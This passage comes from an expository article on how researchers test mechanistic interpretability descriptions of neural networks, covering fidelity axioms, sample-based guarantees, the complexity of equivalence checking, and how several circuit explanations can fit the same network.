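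The textbook method rewrites each clause "p or q" as two implications, "not p → q" and "not q → p", and follows the chains they form. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable leads to its own negation and that negation leads back. This takes time proportional to the number of clauses. The transformer does something cruder:

1. The first layer parses the formula. At the second variable of each clause, attention goes mostly to that variable and the one before it, and the position then stores the whole clause.
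2. The second layer gathers the clauses at the colon and tries out assignments. Its MLP has at least 500 hidden neurons, but only 34 noticeably affect the answer. Each of them responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Neuron 10, for example, fires if the formula is true when x₀ is true and the other variables are false.
3. The network answers "s" if any of these neurons fires strongly enough.

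Five variables have only 32 assignments, so trying them all is feasible, as it would not be with 50.

An assignment satisfies a formula if the formula contains none of the clauses that the assignment makes false. A neuron can therefore be active by default and switch off when any such clause is present, which is an absence rule like those found in GPT-2 small. Palumbo and colleagues show that attention and a single ReLU neuron are enough to compute this rule.

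Step 2 has two versions. The simple version joins a neuron's assignments with "or". The other uses a small decision tree for each neuron and allows exceptions, because satisfying one assignment sometimes lowers the neuron's activation for another.

### Four tests of every step

The tests need two translations, one from the network's vectors to the description's symbols and one back. For the first layer, the symbols are the ten clauses. For the hidden neurons, they are 34 bits, each recording whether a neuron's activation exceeds 0.5. Palumbo and colleagues then state four axioms, each of which must hold for all but a small share ε of inputs:

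- **Prefix equivalence:** running the description from the start up to some step gives the same symbols as running the network to that point and translating.
- **Component equivalence:** the same holds for a single step that starts from the network's own translated state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the description does all the work up to some step and the network finishes from the translated result, the answer stays the same.
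- **Component replaceability:** the answer also stays the same if the description replaces only one step.

With the decision trees, the error rates were as follows. All are upper limits at 95 percent confidence:

| Test | Parsing | Trying assignments | Final "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
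| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The parser's clauses matched on all 80,000 test formulas, so the true error rate is plausibly no higher than 0.004 percent. This treats "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If order matters, the error rate is 85 percent. The 18.2 percent in the middle column looks bad partly because a single wrong bit out of 34 counts as a failure.

The simple version got the neurons wrong on 30.9 percent of formulas, more often than the decision trees did, but its final answers differed from the network's on only 0.3 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for the decision trees. Someone who tested only the outputs would therefore have chosen the version that describes the neurons less accurately.

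Part of the agreement between the description and the network comes from the translations. A neuron counts as firing when its value is above 0.5, but the translation back to vectors sets every firing neuron to 2. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps with the decision-tree version changes about a quarter of the answers.

Testing steps one at a time misses errors that build up. The researchers made the description's parser replace each clause with a random one 1 percent of the time. The component scores for the later steps stayed the same, because those tests start from the network's own state, but the prefix error for the final answer rose from 1.3 to 3.2 percent. If every step is wrong at most 1 percent of the time, the error after *i* steps is only guaranteed to be at most *i* percent, so the guarantee is no longer useful after a hundred steps.

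The axioms require exact equality, so they suit discrete languages best. Palumbo and colleagues also tested the rotation account of a network trained on modular addition. Both equivalence tests failed on every input unless the researchers grouped the continuous values into discrete classes, although the replacement tests were unaffected. The researchers leave two further axioms for future work. These would require that a compiler be able to turn the description back into a network with the same architecture, or even the same weights.

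### What a sample can guarantee

The axioms hold only with high probability on random formulas. An exhaustive test was out of the question, because ten clauses over five variables allow up to 10²⁰ different strings. Learning algorithms face the same problem when they need an equivalence query and have only samples. A standard solution, which *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) credits to Angluin, is to replace the *i*th equivalence query with

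(1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

random inputs, rounded up. If the network and the description agree on all of them, the learner accepts the description. Here ε is the error we are willing to tolerate and δ is the probability of accepting something worse.

If a description is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, the probability that *n* random inputs all miss the errors is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). The formula above chooses *n* so that this last bound equals δ/2ⁱ. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … is at most δ, so the guarantee covers the whole run, however many queries it takes.

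For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 369 samples and the hundredth needs 7,232. For Horn envelopes, Borchmann and colleagues use a larger sample, with *i* in place of *i* ln 2. The sample size doesn't have to grow this quickly. Allowing query *i* a failure probability of δ/(*i*(*i* + 1)) still keeps the total at most δ, and the hundredth query then needs only 1,222 samples.

The result is that, with 95 percent probability, the description disagrees with the network on at most 1 percent of inputs drawn from the same distribution. It doesn't identify those inputs or show how much they matter. Suppose a network computes majority correctly on strings of 50 letters, except when at least 46 are *a*'s. Only 251,176 strings are affected, or about one in 4.5 billion, so uniform sampling will almost certainly miss them. If we first choose the number of *a*'s at random and then their positions,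 about one sample in ten is affected, so the error shows up quickly. For parity, a description that ignores even one position is wrong on half of all strings, so a handful of samples from either distribution exposes the error.

Lowering ε doesn't solve the problem. Ruling out a single bad string of length 50 with 95 percent confidence takes about three times as many random samples as there are strings of that length, so testing them all would be less work.

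Weiss and colleagues searched a recurrent network's state space for counterexamples instead of relying on chance to find them, but their method needs access to a recurrent state. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) returns to sampling, which is a weaker check but works with any network that accepts or rejects its input. Its method learns automata that read trees, such as the nested structure of an expression, and tests them on trees drawn uniformly at random.

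Tests of internal steps have the same statistical problem, and researchers must also choose a distribution of interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score of such a test as an average over random inputs and random interventions. A description that passes when each internal variable has a 10 percent chance of being swapped may fail when the chance is 50 percent, so a score means little unless researchers state both distributions. The simplest bound requires 18,445 runs to estimate the average score to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, and it holds only if researchers fix the number of runs in advance. Asiaee also gives bounds that stay valid if researchers stop early based on the results, or if they sample likely failures more often and correct for this with weights. When Asiaee applied the method to circuits in GPT-2 small, some apparent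 differences between circuit-finding methods lacked statistical support.

### The cost of an exact answer

An exact check has to cover every input, and its cost depends heavily on the language. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether two descriptions in the same language are equivalent:

| Language | Difficulty of equivalence |
|---|---|
| Propositional Horn clauses | polynomial time |
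| Propositional formulas | coNP-complete |
| Łukasiewicz logic | coNP-complete |
| Recursive Datalog | undecidable |
| DFAs | almost linear time |
| LTL[P], with only "previously" | coNP-complete |
| Full LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| First-order logic with order on positions | decidable but non-elementary |
| TL[#] and FO(M), which can count | undecidable |
| General-purpose programs | undecidable |

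Forward chaining can check in linear time whether a set of Horn clauses implies another Horn clause. Two sets are equivalent if each implies every clause of the other.

A coNP-complete problem has short counterexamples, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds them in every case. Methods much faster than exhaustive search may still exist. Checking whether two LTL[P] formulas agree on every string is in this class because any string on which they disagree can be cut down to a short one. For each condition that follows a "previously" in either formula, we keep only the first position where it holds, and we delete all the other letters. Every "previously" keeps its truth value at the remaining positions, so the formulas still disagree. The shortened string has at most as many letters as the formulas have "previously" operators.

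Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. The problem for first-order formulas is non-elementary, which means that the time it needs outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ. First-order logic and full LTL define the same sets of strings, so the difference arises only because first-order formulas can define some of those sets much more briefly.

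With the counting in TL[#], no general procedure can decide whether some string satisfies a given formula. Each letter of a string can stand for one step of a machine with two counters, a simple design that can carry out any computation. A counter's value is the number of increases so far minus the number of decreases, so a TL[#] formula can check that the machine treats a counter as zero only when these numbers are equal. It can track the machine's state similarly, by counting arrivals at and departures from each state. Some string satisfies the formula exactly if the machine eventually halts, and no procedure can decide that for every machine. Formulas that only compare counts of letters, like the one for majority, remain decidable because they reduce to inequalities between whole numbers.

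TL[#] is undecidable, so no procedure can confirm every case in which two formulas agree, but testing longer and longer strings will eventually reveal any disagreement. The same search can fail to find a disagreement between general-purpose programs, which are also undecidable, because a program may never finish on some input.

### Deciding what the network does

These results compare descriptions with each other, but checking a description against a network can be harder. For a feed-forward ReLU network, even deciding whether some input in a given range produces a given kind of output is NP-complete.

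A recurrent network that computes with exact fractions can simulate any computer program. We could build one that accepts exactly the strings that encode a halting run of a given program. Deciding whether this network is equivalent to the automaton that rejects everything would tell us whether the program halts. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved in 2020 that equivalence with an automaton is undecidable even for recurrent language models with a single ReLU layer.

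Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied whether a transformer accepts any input at all. In 2024 they proved that this problem is undecidable for the kinds of transformer that theorists usually analyse. It becomes decidable with fixed-width numbers, because attention can then make only a limited number of distinctions. But it can still be NEXPTIME-hard, which means that some cases provably take exponential time. Real hardware always uses fixed-width numbers, so the undecidability results don't strictly apply to it, but an exact check may still be infeasible in practice.

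### Proofs built on a mechanism

Checking a description can be hard in the worst case but easy for some networks, and knowing how a network works can make the check easier. The soundness check for Datalog rules, for example, needed only a few small graphs once it was clear from the weights that adding facts could never lower an output.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues applied this idea to transformers in their 2024 work on compact proofs. They trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. The direct proof requires running the network on every input, which means about 16.8 million runs for four numbers from 0 to 63.

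A shorter proof uses the fact that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each possible largest number, one can calculate from the weights how much attention the other numbers could receive in the worst case and how much they could then distort the output. If the output is still correct in that case, it is correct for every input with that largest number.

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave tighter bounds. Proof length therefore measures how much understanding an explanation provides. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A description of the mechanism leaves out many small irregularities, and a short proof has to assume the worst case, in which their errors all add up. In a deeper network, these worst-case errors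 would compound from layer to layer.

### Several descriptions that pass

Several different descriptions of the same network can pass every test. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of tiny networks of different widths. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one, because several were equally simple. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

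Similar ambiguity appears in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. In each of three small models, Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and set them to the values they take when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first step's answer, such as "Simba", to the final one. Randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

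Yavuz next tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, 4, 7 or 8 neurons were enough to change the preference, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do this alone. A formula could record this by joining the sufficient subsets with "or", but researchers who stop at the first subset they find will miss the others.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can seem meaningful when it isn't. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries changed nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on this constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal carried information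 about any particular capital.

*Position* (2026) lists assumptions that usually go unstated in such experiments. Patching, for instance, assumes that the chosen components account for every causal path and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant path.

### When the mapping does the work

The tests also depend on how researchers map vectors to symbols. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm for its task. The proof mainly assumes that every layer preserves all information about the input and that every answer is reachable from every layer. The network then only has to carry the information, because a sufficiently complicated mapping can run the algorithm itself. The mapping identifies the input from the network's vector, computes what the algorithm would do, and produces a replacement vector that makes the network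 give that answer.

The researchers trained mappings for Pythia language models on the task with Mary and John. The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order of the names. A nonlinear mapping reached 100 percent on held-out interventions even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear mappings, only the fully trained model came close. As training went on, simpler mappings became enough, so the mapping's complexity provides information that the score alone doesn't.

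*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) draws a more favourable conclusion. If a mapping exists, it is in principle a recipe for controlling the network through the algorithm, which is a real achievement for one fixed behaviour. The paper accepts this as implementation but argues that a good explanation must meet further conditions, including compactness, and a giant mapping is not compact. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly argues that without a simplicity requirement, a network would already count as a causal model of its own behaviour.

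Requiring mappings to be linear can distinguish descriptions that interventions alone can't. Suppose a network stores 1/*x* where the description has *x*. Swapping in the value from another input affects the network and the description in the same way, so interchange interventions can't reveal the difference. Palumbo and colleagues point out that no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve 1/*x*, so with linear translations the wrong description fails prefix equivalence. The linear requirement would also reject a correct description of a network that stores its variables nonlinearly.

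A failed test can also show where a description needs refinement. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs by whether a description holds under interventions on them, then trains a classifier to predict where it will hold. The inputs where the description holds give it an explicit scope.

### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

If many descriptions fit one network, it may be easier to decide whether two networks work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, the method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. It then checks whether a network's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. Resemblance here means that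 a linear map can turn one set of vectors into the other. A score of 1 means the method can't distinguish the two networks, and 0 means it always distinguishes them.

The researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first and two counted. There were 100 networks for each program, and pairs of networks that shared a program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, but pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged only 0.01, although all the networks were at least 96 percent accurate.

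On sentences like the one about Mary and John, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families, and suggests that researchers could study a small Pythia model in place of a large one. But some pairs across families scored unexpectedly high, and the researchers could only guess why. The method also requires each model's circuit to make variants, and its measure of resemblance again assumes that linear maps are the right ones.
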